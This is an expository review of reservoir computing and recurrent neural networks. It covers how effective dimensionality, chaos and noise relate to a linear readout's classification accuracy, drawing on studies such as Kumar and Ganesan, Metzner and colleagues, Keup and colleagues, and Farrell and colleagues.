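The readout received 2,048 measurements of the vibrations for each input value and had to predict the next value of a chaotic time series. This task is prediction rather than classification, but the readout uses the same kind of weighted sum. The error in the table is the squared error divided by the variance of the series, so always guessing the average would give an error of 1. To get these errors, Kumar and Ganesan chose the penalty on large weights separately for each regime.

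| | Below threshold | Parametric resonance | Coherent comb | Chaotic comb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 1.91 | 2.77 | 7.15 | 7.40 |
| Components for 99% of variance | 2 | 11 | 89 | 179 |
| Information processing capacity | – | 160.3 | 18.0 | 5.5 |
| Prediction error | 0.0195 | 0.0005 | 0.0126 | 0.0639 |

The participation ratio rises from left to right, but the error is lowest at parametric resonance. The error fell substantially when the ratio rose from 1.91 to 2.77, then increased substantially when the ratio reached 7.15. The increase was even larger on two other time series, with the same penalty in every regime. On one of them, the Rössler series, the error was 0.007 at parametric resonance, 0.85 in the coherent comb and 3.8 in the chaotic comb.

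*Information processing capacity* measures how many different functions of recent inputs a linear readout can compute. Kumar and Ganesan fed the system random inputs and defined 447,161 target functions, such as the square of the latest input or the product of two earlier ones. They measured the share of each target's variance that a readout could reproduce, then added up the shares that exceeded chance. The total cannot exceed the number of components available to the readout, which was 256. The system reached 63 percent of that limit at parametric resonance and 2 percent in the chaotic comb.

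To find out why, they started 12 copies of the system in different states and gave them all the same inputs. At parametric resonance, the copies became practically identical, apart from a difference in sign that the readout can't detect. With each input value, the distance between them shrank to about 2 percent of what it had been. In both comb regimes, the copies never converged. Their activity still depended on their starting states, which means that much of the variation that raised the participation ratio was unrelated to the input. For a readout, such variation acts like noise within a class.

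This failure begins before chaos does. With a constant driving force, the largest Lyapunov exponent was −0.007 at parametric resonance, 0.00003 in the coherent comb and 0.56 in the chaotic comb. The first two are close to zero, yet only one of those two systems stops depending on its starting state under changing input. A near-zero exponent measured with a constant driving force is therefore not enough to identify a good setting. Stronger variation in the driving force improved prediction in both comb regimes, which suggests that the input then had more control over the activity.

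Kumar and Ganesan note that the extra dimensions of the combs lie in weak components, which the penalty on large weights suppresses. But weak components are also important at parametric resonance. There, 11 components account for 99 percent of the variance, and a readout that uses only these has a capacity of at most 11. If the spectrum is similar for the random inputs, nearly 150 of the 160 units of capacity must come from components that together account for 1 percent of the variance. The simulation contains no noise, so a readout can use these components however weak they are. In a physical device, noise might hide many of them.

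### Dimensionality with and without input

A network's spontaneous activity can be high-dimensional while its activity in response to input is low-dimensional. In *Entropy, Inhibition and Memory in Balanced Spiking Reservoirs*, Rosati, Toschi and Duggento (2026) found this in simulations of 5,000 spiking neurons. They changed the strength of inhibition and the background input, which produced four activity regimes. They did not measure Lyapunov exponents, so these regimes do not form a scale from order to chaos.

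The input was a random sequence of four symbols. Each symbol lasted 50 milliseconds and stimulated its own randomly chosen tenth of the neurons. Separation is the average squared distance between responses to different symbols, divided by that between responses to the same symbol. Rosati and colleagues call this ratio "kernel quality", although it is not a rank. Memory is essentially the share of variance in the previous symbol that a linear readout can recover from the current activity.

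| Activity | Participation ratio without input | Participation ratio with input | Separation | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular, neurons not synchronized | 933 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 0.51 |
| Regular, synchronized | 471 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 0.03 |
| Irregular, synchronized | 1.2 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 0.00 |
| Fast oscillation | 589 | 15.6 | 3.8 | 0.00 |

The regime with the best separation and memory had the most dimensions without input and the fewest with input. The average responses to four symbols span at most three dimensions, so a participation ratio of 4.6 allows little other variation. The ratio of 15.6 in the fast oscillation must include much variation that does not distinguish the current symbol. A readout uses the activity during input, so the participation ratio of a network without input, such as the one Clark calculated for random networks, can be a misleading guide to the readout's accuracy.

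Rosati and colleagues recommend strong inhibition because it gives the resting network many dimensions. The fast oscillation has 589 dimensions at rest but no measurable memory, which is a problem for this explanation. They also removed all connections between the neurons in the best network, leaving only the background noise and the stimulation. The participation ratio during input barely changed, from 4.56 to 4.48, and separation rose slightly, from 5.05 to 5.55. Memory fell from 0.51 to zero. A readout could still identify the current symbol but not the previous one.

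## A reservoir whose class information lies in its smallest components

In the oscillator reservoir of Kumar and Ganesan, components with about 1 percent of the variance probably supplied most of the information the readout could use. Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear Neural Dynamics and Classification Accuracy in Reservoir Computing*, found a more extreme case in a much smaller network. Two versions of the network produced almost identical activity, but a linear readout performed at chance level with one and almost perfectly with the other.

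### Ten neurons, two kinds of response

Each input is a point in a square, given by two numbers x₀ and x₁ between −1 and 1. One neuron receives x₀ and another receives x₁, both with a weight of 0.1. The other eight neurons receive the input only through the recurrent connections, which are random, weak (typically about 0.1) and equally likely to be excitatory or inhibitory. Each neuron also has a bias, a random constant of about 0.1 added to its input. The network receives the same point for six steps, and then the readout assigns it to a class.

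A straight line divides the classes in the first task, and a circle divides them in the second. In the XOR task, opposite quarters of the square share a class. In the last task, each class occupies several separate patches. The table gives the share of points that the readout classified correctly:

| Task | Readout without a reservoir | Reservoir of linear neurons | Reservoir of tanh neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
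| Line | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Circle | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| XOR | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Patches | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

A linear neuron passes on its total input unchanged, so a linear readout of such neurons can only divide the square with a straight line. The tanh neurons respond slightly nonlinearly, which is enough for the other tasks.

To see how the bend changes the activity, Metzner and colleagues ran both networks on the circle task with the same connections, inputs and starting state. The activities differed by only about 0.001, roughly one hundredth of the signal. In both networks, the first two principal components (0 and 1) reproduced the circular arrangement of the inputs, and component 2 did not separate the classes. With tanh neurons, the classes shifted slightly apart along component 3, and a straight line could separate them in the plane of components 3 and 4, whereas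 with linear neurons they overlapped completely in that plane.

### Why the circle task needs biases

To tell the inside of a circle from the outside, the readout has to compute something like x₀² + x₁² and compare it with a threshold. The neurons therefore have to supply squares of the inputs. Near zero, tanh(u) is approximately u − u³/3, which contains no square. A bias of 0.1 shifts the neuron to a part of the curve that does:

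tanh(0.1 + u) ≈ 0.0997 + 0.990u − 0.0987u².

With an input weight of 0.1, u is 0.1x, so the neuron's activity contains a linear term of about 0.1x and a squared term of about −0.001x². For x = 1, the squared term is one hundredth the size of the linear term, which is consistent with the measured difference between the two networks.

The readout must cancel the linear term to isolate the squared term. A second neuron that receives x only from the first, through a connection of strength 0.1, carries the linear term as about 0.01x. It also receives a tenth of the first neuron's squared term, so subtracting ten times its activity from the first neuron's activity cancels both terms. This leaves only about 0.0001x², which comes from the second neuron's own nonlinearity. To turn this into a score of about 1, the readout needs weights of about 10,000 on the first neuron and 100,000 on the second,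 with opposite signs.

When Metzner and colleagues set all biases to zero, accuracy on the circle task fell to chance. The cause is a symmetry that Herteux and Räth (2020) prove in *Breaking Symmetries of the Reservoir Equations in Echo State Networks*. If a tanh reservoir has no biases and has forgotten its starting state, reversing the sign of every input reverses the sign of all its activity. The readout's scores for two opposite points, x and −x, must then average to the readout's constant. Because the task requires positive scores outside the circle and negative scores inside, that constant would have to be both positive and negative. Neurons with a symmetric response, such as cos(u), have a squared term and can solve the task without biases.

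The same argument applies to XOR, because opposite quarters of the square share a class. Separating the classes requires the product x₀x₁, which arises only in a neuron that receives both inputs. The neuron that receives x₀ directly also receives about 0.01x₁ through a recurrent connection. Squaring 0.1x₀ + 0.01x₁ gives a product term of 0.002x₀x₁, and multiplying by 0.0987 leaves about 0.0002x₀x₁. By this estimate, the product term in the neuron's activity is a fifth as large as the squared term.

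Even much weaker nonlinearity was enough for the circle task. Metzner and colleagues replaced tanh(u) with s × tanh(u/s), which becomes straighter as s increases. At s = 100, the function looks perfectly straight over the range the neurons use, but accuracy was still about 0.9. The squared term shrinks in proportion to 1/s², so at s = 100 it was about 10,000 times smaller than at s = 1.

### High variance does not mean high usefulness

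Suppose a representation has two components with a variance of 1, neither of which helps to separate the classes. Now add a third component that separates them perfectly, with one hundredth of the amplitude and therefore a variance of 0.0001. The participation ratio is

(1 + 1 + 0.0001)² / (1² + 1² + 0.0001²) ≈ 2.0002.

The added component raises the participation ratio from 2 to 2.0002 and the accuracy from chance to 100 percent. If the third component instead had a variance of 1 and no relation to the classes, the participation ratio would rise to 3 and accuracy would stay at chance.

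Other summaries of the eigenspectrum are hardly better. The effective rank rises from 2 to 2.001, or to 2.06 when computed from singular values as in RankMe. A variance threshold of 99 percent drops the useful component, because the first two components hold 99.995 percent of the variance. The plain count of dimensions rises from 2 to 3, but noise would raise it too.

The actual reservoir has more components than this example, partly because the analysis pooled activity at all time steps, including those just after the input changed. Metzner and colleagues did not report participation ratios, but a difference of one hundredth in the activity can hardly change the ratio. The linear and tanh networks must therefore have had nearly the same participation ratio, although their accuracies were 0.46 and 0.97, respectively.

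Networks whose connections are all trained show a milder form of the same mismatch. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network trained to report two features, an easy one that a weighted sum can compute and a hard, highly nonlinear one. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained about ten times as much variance as the hard one, although the network used both in the same way. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) attributes such differences partly to the order in which a network learns the features and partly to the larger number of ways to represent a nonlinear feature. It also suggests, more speculatively, that the most interesting signals in brain recordings could lie in components with little variance.

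### What noise and regularization would do

The readout in the ten-neuron experiment had two advantages that a readout of a brain or a physical device would lack. The simulated activity contained no noise, and the training method, the pseudoinverse, did not penalize large weights. Lukoševičius (2012) warns in *A Practical Guide to Applying Echo State Networks* that large weights are a sign that the readout is amplifying tiny differences between units, which makes it very sensitive to any change in conditions. The guide recommends ridge regression by default.

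In the three-component example, suppose that the two classes lie at +0.01 and −0.01 along the small component. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 then pushes 16 percent of the patterns across the boundary. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 misclassifies 46 percent, which is barely better than guessing. In a ten-neuron network, this stronger noise would also raise the participation ratio from 2.0002 to about 2.16, so effective dimensionality would increase while accuracy fell. The same noise would cause almost no errors if the classes lay at +1 and −1 along a leading component.

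A ridge penalty does its damage less directly. It mainly shrinks the influence of small components, but shrinking a score does not change its sign, so the decision could stay the same. The trouble comes from the leading components. In any finite training set, they correlate slightly with the labels by chance. Without a penalty, the small component fits the labels perfectly and leaves nothing for the others to fit. With a strong penalty, most of the fit is missing, and the leading components receive weights based on their chance correlations. For 1,000 training patterns with no noise and normally distributed leading components, the results are:

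| Penalty k | Influence left to the small component | Errors on new patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50% | Almost none |
| 0.001 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 36% |

All three penalties leave the leading components with at least 99 percent of their influence. An experimenter who chose k for a task that depends on those components could therefore conclude that the network carries almost no class information.

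In *Phase transitions from linear to nonlinear information processing in neural networks*, Matsumura and Haga (2025) measured these effects in tanh reservoirs of up to several thousand units. The task was to detect whether the current input, 0 or 1, differed from the one several steps earlier (a delayed XOR). With weak input, the units responded almost linearly and the readout failed. Performance rose steeply once the input weights passed a threshold proportional to the cube root of the noise, so making the noise 1,000 times weaker lowered the threshold by a factor of 10.

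The cube root probably reflects the size of the useful component. These networks have no biases, but the average input of ½ acts like a bias. The product term that XOR needs then scales with the cube of the input weights, and the readout can use it only if it exceeds the noise. Matsumura and Haga do not give this explanation, but they point out that the overall signal-to-noise ratio cannot set the threshold, because the threshold would then be proportional to the noise.

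Replacing the noise with a ridge penalty had a similar effect. A penalty of size k acted like noise with a standard deviation of about √k, so the threshold grew with the sixth root of k. A threshold remained even without noise or a penalty. It fell when Matsumura and Haga stored numbers with more digits, which means the computer's rounding errors were acting as noise.

Variance relative to noise is a better guide than variance alone. *Tackling Sampling Noise in Physical Systems for Machine Learning Applications* (Hu, Angelatos and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that finds the functions of the input that a linear readout can extract from a noisy system and ranks them from lowest to highest noise-to-signal ratio. A component with a variance of 0.0001 and a noise variance of 0.000001 therefore ranks ahead of one with a variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1. In experiments on a quantum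 processor, classifiers that used only the low-noise functions were less prone to overfitting. But the ranking does not use class labels, so a function near the top may still be useless for a particular classification.

### Coupling and the balance of excitation and inhibition

Metzner and colleagues also tested how accuracy depends on the network's dynamics. They used typical connection strengths of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and varied the balance from −1 (all connections inhibitory) to +1 (all excitatory), averaging over 1,000 random networks for each setting. Multiplying the three strengths by the square root of the number of neurons gives 0.32, 0.95 and 1.58. Only the last is above 1, the point at which Clark's very large random networks become chaotic. The balanced ten-neuron network fluctuated irregularly only at this strength.

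At the lowest coupling strength, the network's activity stayed calm, and accuracy hardly depended on the balance. In balanced networks, stronger coupling reduced accuracy on every task, especially the circle and XOR tasks. The input weights rose with the recurrent weights, which should have made the squared terms larger, so the decline is probably due to the irregular activity.

With strong coupling, accuracy on XOR had two peaks, at balances of about −0.75 and +0.75, where seven eighths of the connections have the same sign. One peak lies between oscillation and chaos, and the other between chaos and fixed points. Both were more pronounced in networks of 100 neurons. In the digit experiment, accuracy was also highest near the onset of chaos, but the coupling was varied at only one input strength. On XOR, calm networks with weak coupling could do better than strongly coupled networks at their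 peaks.

In strongly coupled, mostly inhibitory networks, accuracy stayed above 0.9 on most tasks, though not on XOR or the patches, despite strong oscillation. The neurons flipped between values near −1 and +1, and the input changed the activity of neurons that did not receive it directly by only about 0.00001. Accuracy may have stayed high partly because each input lasted an even number of steps (six), so a regular alternation would be in the same phase at every readout. The oscillation would then dominate the pooled variance, bringing the participation ratio close to 1, but would add only a constant to the patterns that the readout receives. Noise of 0.0001 would be ten times as large as the responses of neurons without direct input.

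In the journal version of *Nonlinear Neural Dynamics and Classification Accuracy in Reservoir Computing*, Metzner, Schilling and colleagues (2025) say that chaos "often reduces" performance and report the two peaks for several classification tasks. They added a regression task, in which the readout predicts a number instead of a class, and found the opposite behavior.

### The 2026 follow-up

*Illuminating the black box of reservoir computing* (Metzner, Kinfe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of experiments that used a standard network of 50 neurons, reset before each input. One task divided the input square into a grid of 36 patches and assigned them randomly to two classes. Accuracy was about 0.965 even without recurrent connections, because every neuron received its own mixture of the two inputs and the readout could combine the neurons' curved responses.

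The nonlinearity can also be too weak for this task. When the neurons computed tanh(0.001u), the boundary between the classes was curved but too simple, and accuracy was 0.703. Accuracy rose to 0.974 with tanh(3u) and fell to 0.855 with tanh(30u). A complicated boundary needs high powers of the input as well as squares, but when the nonlinearity is weak, the term for each higher power is far smaller than the one before. Rounding errors probably hide all but the first few terms.

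The effect of chaos appeared in a task that required the network to produce a sequence. Each input came from one of three clusters of points, and the readout had to turn the following activity into ten outputs specific to that cluster. The score is 1 for perfect output and about 0.5 for an untrained readout, whose typical error is as large as the standard deviation of the target. For one set of clusters, the results were:

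| Connection strength × √50 | Dynamics | Score | Error relative to the target's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Quick return to rest | 0.865 | 16% |
| 1 | Slower, oscillating return to rest | 0.910 | 10% |
| 5 | Chaos | 0.643 | 56% |

The score of 0.643 therefore does not mean the network identified 64 percent of the inputs correctly. Scores also varied considerably between sets of clusters. The average score was highest at a strength of about 1.4 on the same scale.

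In the chaotic network, even inputs from the same cluster led to markedly different activity, and the three classes overlapped in the plane of the first two principal components. The leading components did not separate the classes in the circle task either, so this overlap alone would not explain the low score. But the chaotic network's readout had access to all 50 neurons and still made large errors, so even with the smaller components included, the classes were not separated well enough.

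## Chaotic dynamics that separate inputs and then mix them

When a chaotic network had to produce sequences, inputs from the same cluster led to very different activity, and the readout failed. But chaos takes time to scramble activity, and shortly after an input it can make classes easier to separate. In *Transient Chaotic Dimensionality Expansion by Recurrent Networks*, Keup, Kühn and colleagues (2021) calculated the best moment to read out a chaotic network and tested the idea in simulations.

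### A stimulus as a starting state

Their main model is a binary network, in which every neuron is in one of two states, +1 or −1. Each neuron updates at random times, on average once per time τ. Its chance of ending up at +1 depends on the weighted sum of the other neurons' states. The connections are random, with adjustable strength g. The classification task works as follows:

1. The researchers generate 50 patterns, each a random list of ten values of +1 or −1.
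2. They make noisy copies of each pattern by adding a random number with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every value. The copies of one pattern form a class.
3. A noisy copy sets the starting state of ten of the network's 500 neurons. The other 490 always start in the same state, and the network then runs without further input.
4. For each later moment, they train a separate linear readout with one weighted sum per pattern. The sum should be 1 for copies of its own pattern and 0 for all others, and the largest sum decides the class.

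Each readout is trained on 100 copies of each pattern and tested on 20 new ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 affects both the activity the readout receives and the sums it computes.

At the start, only ten neurons carry information. A readout that picks the largest of 50 sums can tell many patterns apart even in ten dimensions, but the sums differ very little. According to the theory of Keup and colleagues, the sum for the correct pattern is only about 10/50, or 0.2, instead of 1. The sum for a pattern that differs in a single value is about 0.16, so noise of 0.1 often makes the wrong sum larger. More dimensions would increase these differences.

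### Dimensionality from distances

Keup and colleagues estimate dimensionality from the number of neurons whose states differ between two responses. Two random lists of d values, each +1 or −1, differ in d/2 places on average, so the estimate is twice the average number of differing neurons. The *signal dimensionality* d_s(t) is this estimate for responses to different patterns at time t, and the *noise dimensionality* d_n(t) is the estimate for responses to noisy copies of the same pattern.

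This definition computes d_s from individual responses, not class averages, so d_s includes the effect of noise. The difference d_s − d_n estimates how many dimensions reliably distinguish the patterns, much like kernel quality minus generalization rank. Neither d_s nor d_n is a participation ratio. The averages of 50 classes span at most 49 dimensions, but d_s can exceed 100 because it counts all neurons that are free to differ.

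### Why classes separate before they mix

Suppose that two copies of the network have the same connections and update times but start in slightly different states. The neurons that differ change the inputs to all the others. Some of these changes are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and the typical change in a neuron's input grows with √d rather than d. The chance that the neuron's next update has different outcomes in the two copies is proportional to this change. Each update also overwrites the neuron's previous state, which removes old differences at a rate proportional to d. Together, these effects give

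τ × (rate of change of d) = √(d_max × d) − d,

where d_max is the level at which new differences appear as fast as old ones disappear. It is proportional to the number of neurons and increases with g, up to 81 percent of the number of neurons. For 500 neurons with g = 0.8 and a tanh response curve, the theory gives a d_max of about 191.

Larger distances grow faster at first. A distance of d = 10 grows at a rate of 34 dimensions per τ, and one of d = 1 at a rate of 13. Different patterns start farther apart than noisy copies of one pattern, so the gap between d_s and d_n widens. Growth is fastest when d reaches a quarter of d_max, or 48 here, and then slows. Distances between classes reach this point first, so distances within classes then catch up. Both eventually approach d_max, where responses from the same class are as far apart as responses from different classes.

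The table gives the theory's values for this network if the noise is negligible at the start:

| Time, in units of τ | d_s | d_n | d_s − d_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 9 | 21 |
| 1.14 | 61 | 36 | 25 |
| 2 | 98 | 76 | 22 |
| 4 | 153 | 143 | 10 |
| 10 | 189 | 188 | 1 |

The ratio of signal dimensionality to noise dimensionality falls from the start. It is more than 3 at time 0.5 and about 1.7 when the difference between the two is largest. Classification can still improve because the number of useful dimensions, initially too small, rises from 10 to 25.

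### The best time to read out

The time of the peak follows from the growth equation in three steps.

1. Taking the square root of d makes the equation linear. The gap between √d and √d_max shrinks exponentially, and after time t the remaining share of it is x = e^(−t/2τ).
2. Let d₀ be the signal dimensionality at the start, and suppose that the noise dimensionality starts close to zero. Then √d_s − √d_n = √d₀ × x, and √d_s + √d_n = 2√d_max × (1 − x) + √d₀ × x.
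3. The product of these two expressions is d_s − d_n. If d₀ is much smaller than d_max, the product is approximately 2√(d₀ × d_max) × x(1 − x), which is largest at x = ½.

Solving e^(−t/2τ) = ½ gives t = 2 ln 2 × τ, or about 1.4τ. The best moment therefore comes after each neuron has updated about 1.4 times on average, almost regardless of connection strength.

For larger d₀ the peak comes earlier, at 2τ × ln(2 − √(d₀/d_max)), which is 1.14τ for the simulated network. Noise that is noticeable at the start makes the peak earlier too. The derivation also assumes a large network with random connections, distances that are small compared with the size of the network, and the same update times for all the responses being compared.

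Linking the peak to the readout also requires assuming that the responses to different patterns are nearly perpendicular and that noise affects all the signal dimensions equally. The correct sum is then about (d_s − d_n)/P for P patterns, which rises from 0.2 to about 0.5 in the example. In the simulations, this formula overestimated the sum but matched its rise and fall well, and accuracy rose and fell similarly.

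Larger networks benefit more because the maximum of d_s − d_n, relative to its starting value, is about ½√(d_max/d₀) + ¼, and d_max is proportional to the number of neurons. For the same ten-value patterns, a hundred times as many neurons would therefore raise this ratio from about 2.4 to 22.

### Simulations of other networks

Keup and colleagues expected a temporary improvement in all strongly chaotic networks, so they repeated the task with other types of network. A *rate network* has units with continuous activity instead of two states. A *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, a standard design in machine learning, adds gates that control what each unit stores and passes on. With 50 classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 2 percent.

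| Network | Units | Accuracy over time |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, chaotic | 500 | Rises to an early peak, then falls to a level above chance |
| Rate, with noise matched to a binary network | 250 | At chance |
| Rate, chaotic, no readout noise | 250 | 100% after the first time step |
| Rate, chaotic, with readout noise | 250 | Low at first, then a later peak |
| Spiking, chaotic | 500 | Rises to an early peak, then falls to a level above chance |
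| LSTM, chaotic | 200 | Rises to a clear peak, then falls |

In the binary network, accuracy stays above chance because the noise in some copies doesn't change any neuron's update. The network's activity is then exactly the same as for the original pattern, so the readout can still identify these copies. According to the researchers' formula, this happens for about one copy in 20 at the settings described above. The spiking network shows a similar effect.

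The spiking neurons inhibited one another and fired 19 times per second on average. Accuracy peaked before the average neuron had fired more than about once, so a chaotic network like this could classify a stimulus within tens of milliseconds. But it would need a reliable starting state, because differences in the other neurons' initial activity would grow too.

Keup and colleagues suggest that animals' sense of smell may work this way. In rats, the accuracy of decoding an odor from the olfactory bulb, the brain's first relay for smell, peaks about 70 milliseconds after inhalation and then declines. In zebrafish, responses to similar odors become more distinct over about 800 milliseconds, but accuracy does not decline afterward. Other mechanisms could produce the same time course, and it is still unknown whether these circuits are chaotic.

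### The same statistics with opposite results

The matched rate network shows that the statistics of individual neurons do not determine how well a readout can classify. Keup and colleagues added noise to the rate units until their activity had the same average, and fluctuated over time in the same way, as that of binary neurons. Even so, responses to different patterns converged on the same state, and readout noise of only 0.0001 reduced accuracy to chance.

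The two networks behave differently because their fluctuations have different sources. In the rate network, the fluctuations come from outside, are the same for every pattern, and are strong enough to suppress chaos. In the binary network, they come from the neurons' own switching, so a different starting state soon leads to different fluctuations. Even a tiny change in input can push a neuron across its threshold and flip its state. Binary networks with hundreds of neurons are therefore chaotic unless their connections are very weak or most neurons rarely change state.

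Without the added noise, the rate network becomes chaotic above g = 1. With g set to 5.8, accuracy reached 100 percent after one time step. By then, each unit had received its own nonlinear mixture of the ten input values. But the resulting differences were tiny, so the readout needed very large weights, like the readout of the ten-neuron reservoir. With noise of 0.0001 at the readout, accuracy stayed low until the differences had grown.

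Keup and colleagues describe this as amplification of the signal-to-noise ratio. Small distances between and within classes grow by the same factor, e^(λt), so their ratio does not change during this phase. The amplification therefore reduces the effect of noise added at the readout, but not of noise already in the inputs. Once the larger distances stop growing, the smaller ones keep growing until they match them, as in the binary network.

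The timing also depends much more on connection strength in rate networks than in binary networks. Just above g = 1, the largest Lyapunov exponent of a rate network is approximately (g − 1)²/2 per time constant of its units, so at g = 1.1 a small difference takes about 140 time constants to double.

### How many dimensions ongoing chaos occupies

The distance between responses is a poor measure of dimensionality in a rate network. In a large chaotic network, activity occupies much less than the full space, but the formula for binary neurons would imply that it fills every dimension, because two responses eventually become completely uncorrelated.

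Clark, Abbott and Litwin-Kumar (2022), in *Dimension of Activity in Random Neural Networks*, calculated the participation ratio for very large random rate networks without external input. It is proportional to the number of units, N, and increases with connection strength up to a limit. The limit is 12.6 percent of N for the units' outputs and 6.0 percent for their summed inputs, before the tanh function is applied. In a network of 1,000 units, the participation ratio of the outputs is therefore at most about 126. *Statistics of correlations in nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2025) also finds that the participation ratio differs between inputs and outputs in any nonlinear network, so it should be calculated from whichever of the two the readout uses.

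The participation ratio stays this low even though any two units are almost uncorrelated. According to the covariance formula of Dahmen and colleagues, a value of 126 for 1,000 units with equal variance requires a typical covariance of only 0.08 times the variance. In larger networks, the typical covariance shrinks as 1/√N but the number of pairs grows as N², so the participation ratio stays at a fixed share of N.

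Just above the onset of chaos, the participation ratio is about N × (g − 1)³/4.27. For 10,000 units at g = 1.1, this is only about 2, although the network's resting state is unstable in about 160 directions. Most of these directions contribute little to the activity, so counting them would greatly overstate the activity's effective dimensionality.

The attractor dimension, which depends on the Lyapunov exponents, is also proportional to N. Engelken and colleagues found that as the coupling strength g increases, the attractor dimension peaks at less than 10 percent of N and then declines slightly, whereas the participation ratio levels off. At strong coupling, most units spend their time near the flat ends of tanh, where small differences shrink, so fewer directions are unstable. Clark later derived all the Lyapunov exponents for very large networks. The results agree closely with simulations,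 including a peak in attractor dimension near g = 10 when the network updates in fairly large time steps.

These results give the dimensionality of activity in random networks that run without input, but they do not show how accurately a readout could classify that activity. Engelken and colleagues found that fluctuating input can greatly reduce the attractor dimension, and Rosati and colleagues found a similar drop in most of the spiking regimes they simulated. Clark and colleagues expect that if low-dimensional input suppresses the chaos, the participation ratio will no longer grow with the size of the network.

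### Networks with a few very strong connections

The calculations above assume that connection strengths follow a bell curve, in which extreme values are very rare. Measurements in the brain suggest a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which most connections are weak and a few are very strong. In the Cauchy distribution, for example, 6 percent of connections are more than ten times as strong as the median one, compared with practically none in a bell curve.

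In *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025) simulated rate networks with heavy-tailed connections. Earlier theory had predicted that infinitely large networks of this kind are always chaotic. Xie and colleagues found that finite ones become silent when their connections are weak enough. The connection strength at which activity appears falls slowly as the network grows, and is still falling between 1,000 and 10,000 units. With bell-curve connections, this threshold soon settles at a fixed value as the network grows.

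Above this point, the largest Lyapunov exponent rises more gradually in heavy-tailed networks, so they stay near the edge of chaos over a wider range of connection strengths, but their activity has fewer dimensions. In networks of 1,000 units near the onset of chaos, heavier tails lowered the attractor dimension considerably and the participation ratio by somewhat less. A handful of extremely strong connections dominate the dynamics, and only a few directions become unstable.

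Xie and colleagues suggest that such networks would need more neurons for tasks that require many dimensions, such as storing several independent memories. They did not test this prediction, but they did train readouts on a delayed XOR task. Heavy-tailed reservoirs performed well over a wider range of connection strengths than those with bell-curve connections, which they attribute to heavy-tailed reservoirs staying near the edge of chaos over a wider range. They did not relate performance to dimensionality, so the experiment does not show whether fewer dimensions helped or hurt.

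## Recurrent networks trained by gradient descent: expansion followed by compression

In a random chaotic network, the classes separate briefly and then mix again, but training the recurrent connections can change this. In *Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks*, Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify an input several steps after it arrived. In one condition, strongly chaotic networks first spread their activity over more dimensions and then brought the members of each class together in time for the readout. Farrell's thesis gives the full methods and results.

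### The task and the two starting points

Each input is a list of d numbers close to one of 60 cluster centers. The centers lie at random positions in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 4, and the inputs in a cluster scatter around its center with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each direction. Thirty of the clusters, chosen at random, belong to one class and the rest to the other, so the tight clusters of the two classes are intermixed.

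The network has 200 units. It receives the input at a single step and then runs without input until a linear readout classifies its activity at step 10. The activity at each step is

h(t) = tanh(W h(t − 1) + x(t) + b),

where x(t) is the input, W holds the recurrent weights and b is a constant for each unit. Training treats the steps as successive layers that share the same weights. For each batch of ten inputs, the training procedure computes how a small change in every weight would affect the error at step 10, then shifts the weights in the direction that reduces it. This is *stochastic gradient descent*, where "stochastic" refers to the random choice of inputs in each batch. Every batch contains new members of the same 60 clusters.

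Before training, each unit receives 99 percent of its own previous activity plus random input from the others. Farrell compared two strengths for the random connections. If every unit were at +1 or −1, the random input to a unit would typically be about 0.2 in the weaker setting and 2.5 in the stronger one. The weaker setting puts the network at the edge of chaos and the stronger one makes it strongly chaotic, as measured by Lyapunov exponents.

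### Three kinds of input

In the first condition, the inputs have 200 dimensions. That is enough for a flat boundary to produce any labeling of the 60 cluster centers, so a readout could solve the task directly from the inputs. Both types of network quickly learned to classify new members of the clusters perfectly.

The trained networks also compressed the inputs, although the task did not require it. By the sample-size formula for the participation ratio, 60 random centers in 200 dimensions have an effective dimensionality of about 46. The effective dimensionality of the networks' representations started close to that of the inputs and dropped to a low value by step 10. Patterns moved closer to others in their class and farther from those in other classes.

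Training made the edge-of-chaos network stable, so after step 10 its activity settled into fixed points and its classes stayed separate. The strongly chaotic network remained chaotic, and after step 10 its classes began to mix again in the plane of the first two principal components. *Internal representation dynamics and geometry in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes a similar dependence on timing in a network that received images one row of pixels at a time. Its activity also expanded and then lost dimensions, and its accuracy dropped sharply when blank rows followed the image.

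In the second condition, the inputs have only two dimensions, although each of the 200 units receives a mixture of the two numbers. By Cover's formula, a straight line can produce only 3,542 of the roughly 10¹⁸ labelings of 60 centers, so the network has to add dimensions. Effective dimensionality rose until about step 7 in both types of network, but it rose much more in the strongly chaotic one, where it then fell until step 10. The strongly chaotic network reached near-perfect accuracy, and the edge-of-chaos network did worse.

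Farrell also trained a separate readout at every step to see when the classes became linearly separable. In the strongly chaotic network, the classes were separable by step 10 even before training. The expansion therefore came largely from the random connections, while the compression after step 7 was learned. In the untrained edge-of-chaos network, the classes were far from separable.

In the third condition, each of the two input numbers went to a single unit. The strongly chaotic network again came close to perfect accuracy, while the median accuracy of the edge-of-chaos networks stayed at about 75 percent. Training increased the expansion in the strongly chaotic network, but no clear compression followed.

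| | 200 dimensions, all units | Two dimensions, all units | Two dimensions, two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of chaos: effective dimensionality after training | Falls until step 10 | Rises a little until about step 7 | Hardly rises |
| Edge of chaos: accuracy | Perfect | Below that of the chaotic network | About 75% |
| Strongly chaotic: effective dimensionality after training | Falls until step 10 | Rises until about step 7, then falls | Rises, with no clear fall |
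| Strongly chaotic: accuracy | Perfect | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |

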